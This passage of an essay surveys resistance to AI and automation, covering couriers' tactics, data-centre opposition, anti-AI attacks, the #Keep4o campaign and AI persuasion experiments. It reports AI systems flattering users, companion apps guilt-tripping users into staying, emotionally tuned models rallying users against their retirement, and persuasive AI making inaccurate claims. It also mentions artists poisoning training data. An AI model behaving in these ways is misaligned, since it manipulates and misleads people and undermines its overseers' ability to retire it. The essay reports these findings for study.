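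Bonini and Treré cite another international survey, in which 49% of gig workers said they had joined strikes or protests. Either figure could be far from the true share, because nobody has a full list of platform workers to sample at random. The ILO's interviewers approached people at places like petrol stations and restaurants, so they should have reached more than just activists. About two-thirds of those who had taken action told the ILO that they hadn't yet got what they wanted.

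Urban Company's workers initially won concessions by protesting. In October 2021, a woman in New Delhi attempted suicide after the company blocked her account, and a video about it spread through WhatsApp groups. The company met a delegation of workers but offered nothing useful. After sit-ins, marches and road blockades threatened its reputation, it accepted 12 of their 13 demands, including a cap on its commission and the right to cancel jobs without a penalty. It then sent some of the protesters legal notices. Others could still use their accounts but stopped getting jobs through them, a punishment that is hard to prove.

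Some of these women had already consulted lawyers, who told them they needed proof of employment, but all they had was the platform's standard terms. Italian unions had more success in court. In December 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's ranking had discriminated against couriers, because it treated those who missed a shift because they were on strike or ill like anyone else who failed to turn up. By then, Deliveroo had dropped the ranking.

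Courts usually judge a system after it has harmed workers, so unions have also pressed for rights that apply beforehand. In Spain, a 2021 law requires companies to tell workers' representatives how algorithms affect their conditions, and unions and the delivery company Just Eat agreed to set up a joint "Algorithm Commission". The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, bars platforms from shutting down workers' accounts through automated decisions alone. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

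Many workers leave. Nadim Hammami delivered for Just Eat and Deliveroo in Florence for several years before he and other couriers founded a cooperative, Robin Food, in 2021. But quitting puts little pressure on a company that can easily replace people. The courier company Schaupp studied trained newcomers in a group video call, and the retailer needed only a day and a half, because workers followed instructions from the software. An organiser told him that high turnover made it hard to build a union.

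### Generative AI at work

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, affects people whose skills had protected them from management by algorithms. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States, including illustrators, writers, musicians and a game designer. Eight never used generative AI, and nine disliked it. Many saw art as something a community makes together, and thought companies had taken that work without asking. The interviews show that refusal takes continual effort, as more workers have to use the technology or risk losing their jobs. Taylor and colleagues recruited the artists through Reddit and Twitter, so the study can't establish how common refusal is among artists.

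Artists have also tried to keep AI companies from using their work. Some fan fiction writers have taken their stories offline. Others have tried data poisoning, which means publishing material meant to make an AI model learn the wrong things, and computer scientists have built tools to help artists protect their pictures. Removing work doesn't affect copies developers already have, and developers can filter out material they suspect. A few thousand artists are therefore unlikely to ruin a large model, though they may make some of their own work less useful to it.

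Screenwriters got further because they could stop production. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, and its new contract set these rules for film and television studios:

- Studios can't count text written by AI as a writer's work or as source material, so they can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay.
- They can't require a writer to use AI, and must say if any material they hand over came from it.
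- A writer may choose to use AI if the studio agrees.

The guild did not win a ban on training AI with its members' scripts, but it reserved the right to challenge the practice. The contract ran until 1 May 2026, so writers had to defend these rules again within three years, much as dockworkers have to renegotiate the use of cranes.

Video-game performers struck for almost eleven months before their union suspended the strike in June 2025. Under their contract, a company needs a performer's consent to make a digital copy of her voice or movements. She can also suspend her consent during a strike, which stops the company from using the copy to generate new material, a practice that could weaken the strike.

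Office workers rarely have such contracts, and some reports suggest that they are turning to sabotage. In March 2025, Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, published a survey of 1,600 Americans, half of them executives, in which 31% of employees admitted to "sabotaging" their employer's AI strategy. The survey's leading example of sabotage was refusing to use AI tools or their output. This could include an accountant who found the tool unreliable and did the figures herself, although she had damaged nothing. Jamie Woodcock warned against this kind of relabelling. The result is decent evidence that many employees avoid AI at work, but it doesn't show how many deliberately try to make it fail. Writer also has a commercial interest in telling executives that they have a problem with AI adoption.

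### Does resistance keep the system running?

These findings may show that quiet resistance survives automation. Bonini and Treré found strikingly similar tricks in five very different countries, and Schaupp found workers dodging control at all four of his companies, despite predictions that the software would make resistance impossible. Some workers benefited, for example by getting a better price for a bad delivery or by not having to wear a glove.

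A gloomier reading is that these tactics improve the system and help people put up with it. Couriers who learn shortcuts from their chat groups deliver more food in an hour, which benefits the platform. In Mexico and China, couriers who had reached their daily target logged off so that colleagues could reach theirs, a generous act that also helped everyone meet the company's targets. Stefano, a photographer in Livorno who took up delivery work during the pandemic, said of his chat group, "Without the support of this WhatsApp group, I would have already quit the job."

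Michael Burawoy found that making a game of the quotas in his machine shop led workers to accept them. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (Minotakis, 2026) revisits his idea that work itself can produce consent, now that software does much of the managing. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a two-year study of Amazon warehouse workers, also describes their ways of coping as games. Platforms now design such games themselves. Couriers post screenshots of how far they have ridden, and the most enthusiastic work ten or twelve hours a day.

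Workers also supply data that companies can use to replace them. The online retailer Schaupp studied used records of warehouse workers' movements to automate part of their job with robots. At the electrical factory, managers told skilled assemblers to write digital instructions that "any random person from the street" could follow. These workers were doing what their employers asked, and obedient workers train the system at least as well as disobedient ones, so the risk of training it is a weak argument against resisting. The argument is stronger for refusing orders, since a platform that records every refusal can learn the lowest price each courier will accept.

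I think the gloomier reading is right about most individual tricks but wrong about collective refusal. If every courier took shortcuts, the platform would get faster deliveries and could cut the rate. But if they all turned down low-paying orders, it would have to pay more or leave customers without their food. Refusal works only while the platform needs couriers and they can reach one another, and the ILO's figures suggest that most don't act together.

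Workers' chat groups can also lead to open protest. In August 2020, the Indian delivery company Swiggy announced a pay cut in at least four cities. A few couriers started a WhatsApp group and invited others, and within two weeks more than 500 people were protesting outside the company's office in South Delhi. They went on to form a union and strike in several cities the following month. After workers at Urban Company protested, managers joined their WhatsApp groups to find out whose accounts to block.

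## How have people opposed AI so far, and how much of it has been violent?

Couriers and warehouse workers have mostly resisted the software that manages them. Many other people object to AI more generally, and most of those who have acted on their objections have done so legally. In the United States, they mainly oppose data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, and hundreds of local groups campaign against new ones. Far fewer people have broken into building sites or smashed windows, and there are only a few reported attacks on people's homes.

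### What people tell pollsters

In October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both main parties, told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In September, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one.

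Americans' attitudes to AI are not typical of the world. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of people in 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

Quinnipiac's figure implies that nearly 200 million of the about 270 million adults in the United States are worried about AI, but hardly any of them have joined a protest against it. Telling a pollster that you are worried takes little effort. Some people may be only mildly concerned, and others may think they can't do anything useful, since one person has almost no influence over how fast companies in California or China develop AI.

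People can do something about a data centre planned for their own community, and 59% of Americans oppose having one built there, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Suppose a developer wants to build one beside Ruth's town and seven councillors will decide. By going to the meeting, Ruth might raise the chance of a refusal by one in a hundred, compared with one in a million for the national uprising. If she would pay $2,000 to avoid having the data centre next door, going is worth $20 to her, and she doesn't risk prison. This may be why so much of the opposition to AI takes place in council chambers.

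### The fight over data centres

Data centres need large amounts of electricity, water and land, and often new power lines and substations. The best-known count of opposition to them comes from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. The project says its work is objective and nonpartisan, but it also sells detailed reports on the subject, which are worth more to customers if the opposition looks serious.

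Its latest quarterly figures, for April to June 2026, show 843 opposition groups across every state except Hawaii, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Another tracker, Relae, counts only projects cancelled because of local opposition.

| Tracker | Period in 2026 | Projects | Planned investment | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
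| Data Center Watch | April to June | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Relae | July to September | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled |

The 45 projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. The true share of all projects may be lower, because a tracker is more likely to notice projects that people are already fighting. A project counted as "delayed" may still be built, perhaps only six months late, and a developer who loses in one county can try another.

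It isn't clear whether the movement is still growing. The number of groups roughly doubled early in the year, to 833 according to *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026). It rose by only ten in the following quarter, when the number of disrupted projects fell by 40%. But the 16 cancellations Relae counted were more than double the seven it counted in the same months of 2025. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and banned four through zoning rules, and that developers withdrew the other five.

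State politicians have joined the opposition to data centres. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria, or temporary bans, in 14 states, and Maine fell one House vote short of adopting one. By September, New York had launched a statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, and Cleveland's council had approved a temporary pause. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida acting before anyone had proposed a particular project, to give themselves time to write rules on water, electricity and land. Voters in several places voted on data-centre measures in the November midterm elections, and some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives called for a national moratorium.

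Much of this opposition would probably have happened even if the data centres had nothing to do with AI. People who worry about their water supply or electricity bill might fight a chemical plant just as hard. Moratoriums end, and developers who accept the new rules can then build. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet are still adding data centres, and TechRadar reports that developers have started to fight back and win. Local opposition has made AI's expansion slower and more expensive in some places, but it has not come close to stopping it.

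### Marches and hunger strikes

On 18 July 2026, the right-wing non-profit Humans First organised a National Day of Action, with protests against 120 data-centre projects in 37 states, including 18 in Texas and one in Wasilla, Alaska. Its chair, Amy Kremer, a supporter of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, had predicted a revolt on the scale of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009.

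In The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*, Virginia Heffernan reports from the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where a few dozen people stood in heavy rain shouting "We want water, not AI!" One of them told her that everybody was starting to revolt. If all 120 protests had drawn 50 people each, the national total would have been 6,000, a tiny fraction of Chenoweth's threshold of 3.5% of the population. But the Day of Action brought together people from the left and right, which is unusual in American politics and gives legislators of both parties a reason to pay attention.

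Online campaigns attract far more people because joining one takes less effort. More than 500,000 people signed a Change.org petition against a single project in Tennessee, according to TechSpot, although people can sign from anywhere.

Smaller groups oppose the development of AI itself. Pause AI wants governments to halt work on the most powerful systems, and Stop AI wants a permanent ban. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and two other men did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Both companies carried on developing AI. Hunger strikes usually work only when the strikers' deaths would embarrass their opponent or anger the public, and few people had heard of these three men.

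### Occupations, vandalism and attacks

Some opponents have felt strongly enough to break the law, but have not been violent. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that American police have arrested scores of people at local meetings about data centres for protesting or for defying the officials in charge.

The largest confrontation took place in Amsterdam in November 2026. A coalition called Stop Dirty Data Centers wanted to stop the expansion of AI data centres and objected to powering them with fossil-fuel generators. Its supporters had already broken into a Microsoft construction site once. When they returned, police confiscated tools from them and let them protest peacefully. Some then entered the site "with violence", according to the police account in Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. Officers arrested between 150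 and 200 people on suspicion of trespassing, and reported damage and suspected theft. The protesters may describe the day differently, and not everyone arrested had necessarily damaged something.

In Montreal in September, vandals smashed the windows of a building belonging to Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute, and covered its walls in graffiti. They also damaged the offices of a nearby AI company. One slogan was "burn the data centers". Police think about ten people took part. They questioned a 25-year-old woman who was near the scene and released her without conditions. The headline on Wilkins's article uses the word "ransack", but in the statement the article quotes, police mentioned only broken windows and graffiti. Wilkins presents the attack as what happens when elected officials ignore people. That is a guess, because nobody knows who the vandals were or whether they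 had ever tried to persuade an official.

The most serious case is an alleged attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Prosecutors say that in April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence, threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and carried a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives. He has pleaded not guilty to federal and local charges, including attempted murder. His public defender told journalists in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, and accused prosecutors of oversimplifying the case, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If she is right, the case is poor evidence of how opponents of AI in general might behave, even if he did write against AI companies.

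AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, which summarises a report in the Guardian, lists several other incidents:

- A member of Indianapolis's city council found that someone had fired shots through his home and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".
- Italian police arrested an Instagram influencer on suspicion of planning attacks on technology, inspired by Theodore Kaczynski.
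- Two men who attacked a mosque in San Diego, and called themselves ecofascists, gave "AI slop", or low-quality material made by AI, as one of their motives.

The Indianapolis shooting seems to be a direct attempt to frighten an official out of a decision about AI. The mosque attack is much harder to classify as anti-AI violence, because the men chose to attack Muslims and AI was one complaint among several. People would include it to show that anti-AI violence was spreading or leave it out to play the problem down, and with so few cases, that choice makes a large difference to the total.

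### Anti-technology extremism

Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence, predicted something like this before most of these attacks. Lubrano (2025) introduced his book *Stop the Machines* by suggesting that people might rise up against machines before any machine led an uprising. He also told Combs (*Anti-tech extremism*, 2025) that problems such as job losses could increase support for anarchists and eco-extremists.

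Lubrano found hostility to technology in three violent movements. Insurrectionary anarchists want to destroy all authority, eco-extremists attack people and property in the name of wild nature, and eco-fascists combine environmentalism with racism. They disagree about almost everything else, but all three see technology as one "mega-machine" and conclude, like Kaczynski, that all of it must be destroyed, even though they consider some devices more harmful than others. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, noted in June that AI has become a major focus because it is a powerful symbol of the system.

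In her November article for GNET, Jordyn Abrams also distinguished extremists whose entire aim is to destroy technology, or one type of it such as AI, from those who add a complaint about technology to an ideology they already hold. The San Diego attackers seem to belong to the second group, and Germany's Volcano Group may too. According to Tech Policy Press, the Volcano Group sabotaged a Tesla factory because it opposed the company's head, Elon Musk, whom it called a "techno-fascist".

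According to the same article, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, thinks AI can produce grievances about the economy, the power of the state and other institutions, and people's personal and social lives. He also describes an "accountability gap", because it is often hard to identify who is responsible when AI harms someone. Arendt made a similar point about bureaucracy. The 2026 cases don't fit this very well, because the man accused of attacking Altman's home and whoever shot at the councillor's targeted individuals they apparently held responsible. When it is unclear who is responsible, people may blame whoever is most famous.

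Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) blame the industry's own language. If companies keep telling people that AI will transform their lives whether they like it or not, some may become desperate. This is plausible, though nobody seems to have tested it. If so, a few victories over data centres could make violence less likely by showing that AI's spread isn't inevitable.

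Radical aims don't always lead to violence. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that Anti-Tech Revolution wants to dismantle the whole technological system but says it will use only legal and non-violent means. The institute also warns against treating members of Pause AI or Stop AI as extremists. Governments that do so could close off peaceful means of opposition to people who are still using them.

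### Does fear of technology lead to violence?

A 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence*, which Abrams quotes, found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. In statistics, a "robust" result is one that holds up when researchers change how they calculate it, though the effect may still be small.

The association could have several explanations. Fear of technology might make people more willing to accept violence. Distrust of the government and an expectation that society will collapse might lead someone both to fear AI and to approve of violence. Or people who already sympathise with extremists might pick up a fear of technology from the material they read. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and see which attitude came first.

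Even if fear increases support for violence, supporting violence is very different from committing it. In a 2022 national survey of 8,620 people, roughly a quarter of Democrats and 35% to 50% of Republicans, depending on how strongly they identified with the party, said violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political aims. Pear reports in *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* that fewer than 3% of respondents said they were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for a political purpose. Most people who say in a survey that they are willing to commit violence never do.

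Fear of AI would also be almost useless for identifying future attackers. Nearly 200 million Americans worry that AI threatens human survival. Even if a thousand of them were prepared to attack someone over AI, and no one else was, only about one worried person in 200,000 would be dangerous. Extremist groups may well try to recruit people who fear technology, but almost none of those people will join.

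### Support for political violence in general

If AI were pushing large numbers of Americans towards violence, surveys might show more people approving of violence. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have asked about this since 2022, according to the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*. They survey the same people repeatedly, so they can see whether individuals change their minds.

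*Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025* found that the share of respondents who thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims rose from 32.3% in 2024 to 35.6% in 2025, while respondents' willingness to commit violence themselves did not change. Garen Wintemute, who leads the research, described the results as "relative stability" in UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026).

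Support for political violence then fell by mid-2026 on 51 of the 53 measures that Wintemute tested, according to *Good News on Political Violence* (Kleinfeld, 2026). *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people also became less willing to do physical harm themselves. Kleinfeld, who studies political violence, had feared the opposite after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. She adds that threats and harassment against local officials later dropped to the lowest level since the Bridging Divides Initiative began recording them. These officials vote on data centres, so the shooting in Indianapolis doesn't seem to be part of a general wave of violence.

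The fall was less universal than some of these summaries suggest. *Study Finds Support for Political Violence Declining* (Knighton, 2026), an opinion article on a gun-rights website, quotes the study at length. MAGA Republicans agreed more strongly than in 2025 with all three statements that violence might be needed, but only one increase was statistically significant. Americans as a whole became slightly more likely to expect a civil war, which is different from wanting one. The changes were also small. Average agreement that force might be needed to save "our American way of life" fell by only about 0.05 points.

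The figure of about a third who support violence is probably too high. It includes anyone who thinks violence is justified for even one of 20 aims, and respondents may have very different acts in mind. In UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered*, researchers who ran four survey experiments say vague questions exaggerate support. Good Authority, a political science website, reports that when Sean Westwood and his colleagues described specific violent acts, most people wanted the attacker punished.

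These surveys measure support for political violence in general, so support for attacks on AI companies could still be growing. Attacks can also happen while public support falls, because one person can throw a firebomb without anybody's approval. But a violent mass movement would need many sympathisers, and the surveys show no sign that one is forming.

### Are they new Luddites?

Journalists and technology executives often call opponents of AI "new Luddites", but the label fits the largest group, people who fight data centres, least well. These residents have all sorts of jobs, and some probably use AI at work. They want to keep a building out of their area, whereas the Luddites were defending their wages and jobs. The closest equivalents to the Luddites today are the dockworkers and screenwriters who went on strike without needing to break anything.

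Unlike the Nottinghamshire Luddites, the vandals in Montreal don't seem to have been bargaining when they broke things. An institute or a company can do little to satisfy a slogan about burning data centres. The Indianapolis note, with its demand and threat, is closer to the letters employers received from Ned Ludd. The Amsterdam protesters also had a clear demand, but they made it in public and in a country where they could vote.

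The biggest difference is that the Luddites had few lawful means left, while data-centre opponents can speak at a meeting, sue, vote out a councillor or put a question on the ballot, and they often win. People who can block a data centre legally have little reason to attack it. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects that Relae counted.

People who fear for their jobs, or for human survival, have weaker legal options than those who fear for their water supply. A council can refuse permission for a data center, but it can't decide whether an insurance company replaces its clerks with AI, or how powerful a system OpenAI may train. National governments could regulate both, and Americans can vote for candidates who promise to do so, but no single meeting or ballot measure will settle either question. If violence over AI does grow, more of it may come from people worried about jobs or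 survival.

American councils can refuse data centres only as long as their states let them. If a state or the federal government overruled the refusals, residents would lose what they had won by lawful means, and their position would be much closer to that of the weavers whose petitions Parliament ignored.

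## Would people living under AI want to resist it?

Americans who fight data centres can remember their towns without them. People who had spent decades in an AI-dominated society, or grown up in one, would have less to compare it with and might come to accept or even like it. Psychologists and philosophers have described several ways this could happen, as well as an opposite tendency to want something more because somebody has taken it away. Both tendencies appeared in August 2025, when thousands of people protested against an AI company for withdrawing an AI they loved.

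### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are desires that shrink to fit what a person can get, without the person noticing. Unlike the fox, a man who can't afford a boat and deliberately takes up chess instead knows what he has done. If we judge the fox's life only by whether he has what he wants, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm.

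The economist Amartya Sen thought very deprived people often adapt like this. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the worst-treated people in India, so Sen concluded they had learned to expect little. But the widows may have known they were ill and seen no point in telling an interviewer, much as people under a dictatorship hide their opinions.

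In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their water as dirty. After a government programme taught them about both, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

Outsiders can also see adaptation where there is none. When Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The Disability Paradox* (1999), about 54% of those with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Many able-bodied people find this hard to believe, but the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that they can't dismiss such answers as adaptation without first assuming that a disabled life must be bad. Similarly, someone who lets software plan her week may have lost the wish to run her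 own life, or she may never have liked planning.

### Defending the system

In 1994 the social psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed that people want to believe their society is fair even when it treats them badly, because believing it is unfair is distressing. They called this system justification. Jost and other colleagues later went further and predicted that people at the bottom would sometimes defend the system more than people at the top, since they had more distress to relieve. In 2003 they reported that poor Americans were more likely than rich ones to say that large differences in pay are needed to make people work hard.

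System justification theory's stronger prediction, that low-status people support the system more than high-status people do, has done badly. Mark Brandt tested it in 2013 using surveys of 151,794 people in the United States and many other countries. On average, low-status people supported the system about as much as high-status people, or less. Defenders of the theory can still make the weaker claim that many disadvantaged people support a system that works against them. Many do, but some may hope to rise within it or think the alternatives are worse.

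In *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (2010), Kristin Laurin, Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay told some Canadians that moving abroad was about to get harder. These people were then more likely to attribute inequality between men and women to real differences between the sexes instead of an unfair society. If this holds generally, people would justify an AI-dominated society partly because they couldn't leave it. But the samples were small, and many psychology experiments from that period have failed to replicate.

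### Needing it

People can also depend on a system without coming to like it. Before four Polish clinics introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths, their doctors found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients. Afterwards, when the same doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 22.4%. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, who reported this in 2025, think the doctors had lost some of their skill. The study covered only 19 doctors, and because it wasn't randomised, a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

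Better design can prevent some of this. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes an experiment with 199 people in which some versions of an AI adviser made users think harder about its recommendations. Those users followed bad advice less often but rated the adviser less favourably. A company that wants satisfied customers therefore has a reason to sell a version that weakens their judgement.

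Liu and colleagues also cite a study of 5,172 customer-support workers, in which an AI assistant let people with two months' experience perform about as well as unassisted colleagues with more than six. The least skilled workers gained the most, so they would probably lose the most if it disappeared. Someone in that position might resent the system but still oppose switching it off, more because they would struggle without it than because they approved of it.

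### The campaign to save GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for 451 days. Many users loved its warmth, although critics called one version "borderline sycophantic" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026).

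Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the #Keep4o protest. In about 27% of them, the writer expressed attachment to the model, and in 13%, the writer mentioned relying on it for work or other tasks. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

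The campaign lasted much longer than those nine days. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to the end of March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. These shares are approximate because an AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, so hardly any of ChatGPT's some 800 million weekly users in late 2025 joined in.

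These users were loyal to the model and furious with the company that owned it. If people ruled through AI, this attachment could turn subjects against their rulers, at least when the rulers changed something their subjects loved. If an AI system itself ruled, attachment would be more likely to protect it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

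### Companions in China

Chinese users lost their AI companions when ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down their companion services rather than adapt them to new government rules. The rules, which came into force on 15 July 2026, require companies to watch for emotional dependence and to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) justifies them with a survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people. Xinhua is the state news agency, so it had reason to choose an alarming figure.

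ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said. Some users deleted the apps in protest or urged others to phone the authorities. Others sued, according to 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese magazine article about people who lost AI lovers. Those who sued insisted that they weren't emotionally dependent and were defending their digital intellectual property, which may have been true or just easier to say in public. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, understood their anger but thought nobody could take on the big companies. She reread her old messages at night without telling anyone.

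Companies can encourage this sort of attachment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In roughly two out of five, the app pressured the user to stay, for example by making them feel guilty. In follow-up experiments, such replies kept people chatting much longer, but out of curiosity and anger more than enjoyment. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence that people are happy with a system.

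### Wanting back what someone has taken

The American psychologist Jack Brehm explained the opposite tendency in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). When people believe they are free to do something and somebody threatens or removes that freedom, they try to get it back, and the forbidden option looks more attractive. In the early 1970s the county that includes Miami banned laundry detergents containing phosphates. Michael Mazis found that shoppers there rated the banned detergents more highly than shoppers in Tampa did, where the detergents were still legal.

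A 1972 study found that couples grew more in love when their parents interfered, which became known as the Romeo and Juliet effect. Colleen Sinclair, Kristina Hood and Brittany Wright repeated the study in 2014 and found no such effect. People whose families disapproved of their relationship tended to feel less love and commitment. So Li's comparison with disapproving parents doesn't mean that the ban strengthened her attachment.

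Lai found something like reactance in the #Keep4o posts. About half of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" (16 of 31) also made claims about rights or choice, compared with about 15% of the other posts. They did not express grief more often. The numbers are tiny, and a person who writes "forced" may already be thinking about rights, so this shows at most that resentment at losing a choice and talk of rights tend to occur together.

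Reactance also seems to weaken once a loss looks final. In a 2012 experiment by Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons, people who read that a lower speed limit would definitely take effect became more favourable to it, while those who read that it probably would became more hostile. Laurin later tested this outside the laboratory in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably in the days just after it began than in the days just before, and Americans' views of Donald Trump's first presidency shifted in the same way.

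The GPT-4o campaign partly fits this pattern. Wu found that posts peaked around the model's retirement, then gradually declined. Some of those who stopped posting may have accepted the loss, and others may have given up. But in October 2026 a core of supporters was still campaigning, asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that others could run it, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports. One complained that OpenAI considered the model too outdated to keep but too valuable to give away.

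All this suggests that people are most likely to resist AI rule when it suddenly takes away something they are used to and the loss still looks reversible. Gradual disempowerment would involve few such losses. Brehm's theory also gives no reason to expect resistance from people who never had the freedom, so the first generation to live under AI would probably resent it more than their grandchildren would.

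### Talking people round

If AI could persuade people, rulers might not wait for them to adapt. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of AI persuasion so far. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI that argued for a set position. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

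A conversation of about nine minutes moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the AI's position. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Making many factual claims worked best, but nearly 30% of the claims in the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

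Newer models can beat skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. AI outdid the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Its advantage over them disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

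A ruler would therefore have to keep persuading people, which an AI that talks to everyone every day could do. No experiment has tested persuasion of this kind. Participants in these studies were paid to listen, and afterwards they could still hear opposing views from friends and newspapers. Without those opposing views, daily persuasion could have a much larger effect, or people could learn to ignore it, as many citizens of communist countries learned to ignore slogans.

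Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the second, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. Opponents of AI rule could use the same technique to get inactive sympathisers to act, provided the rulers let them use the AI. However, signing a petition is easy, so it is little evidence of whether anyone would strike or risk prison.

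### Loyalists and radicals

In August 2026, Jedlička argued that attachment and reactance, as well as jobs, could drive a conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". As AI takes over more care, teaching and companionship, some people would bond with it and campaign for it, while others would feel supervised and restricted by it. The conflict could become self-reinforcing once each side defined itself against the other. He presents this as a plausible path, not a firm prediction, and expects it to vary between countries.

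His evidence for attachment includes a 2026 study in which young children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak and turned to them for comfort when their mothers left the room. He acknowledges that nobody has conclusive evidence yet that AI replaces human relationships in the long run.

Members of the #Keep4o campaign don't fit well into either camp, because they loved an AI model and also demanded their rights from the company that controlled it. In China, too, the people most attached to AI were the ones who phoned the authorities to complain. Attachment and reactance may therefore be poor ways to sort people into opposing camps, and jobs may be a better one. Most people might belong to neither camp.

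### A contented subject

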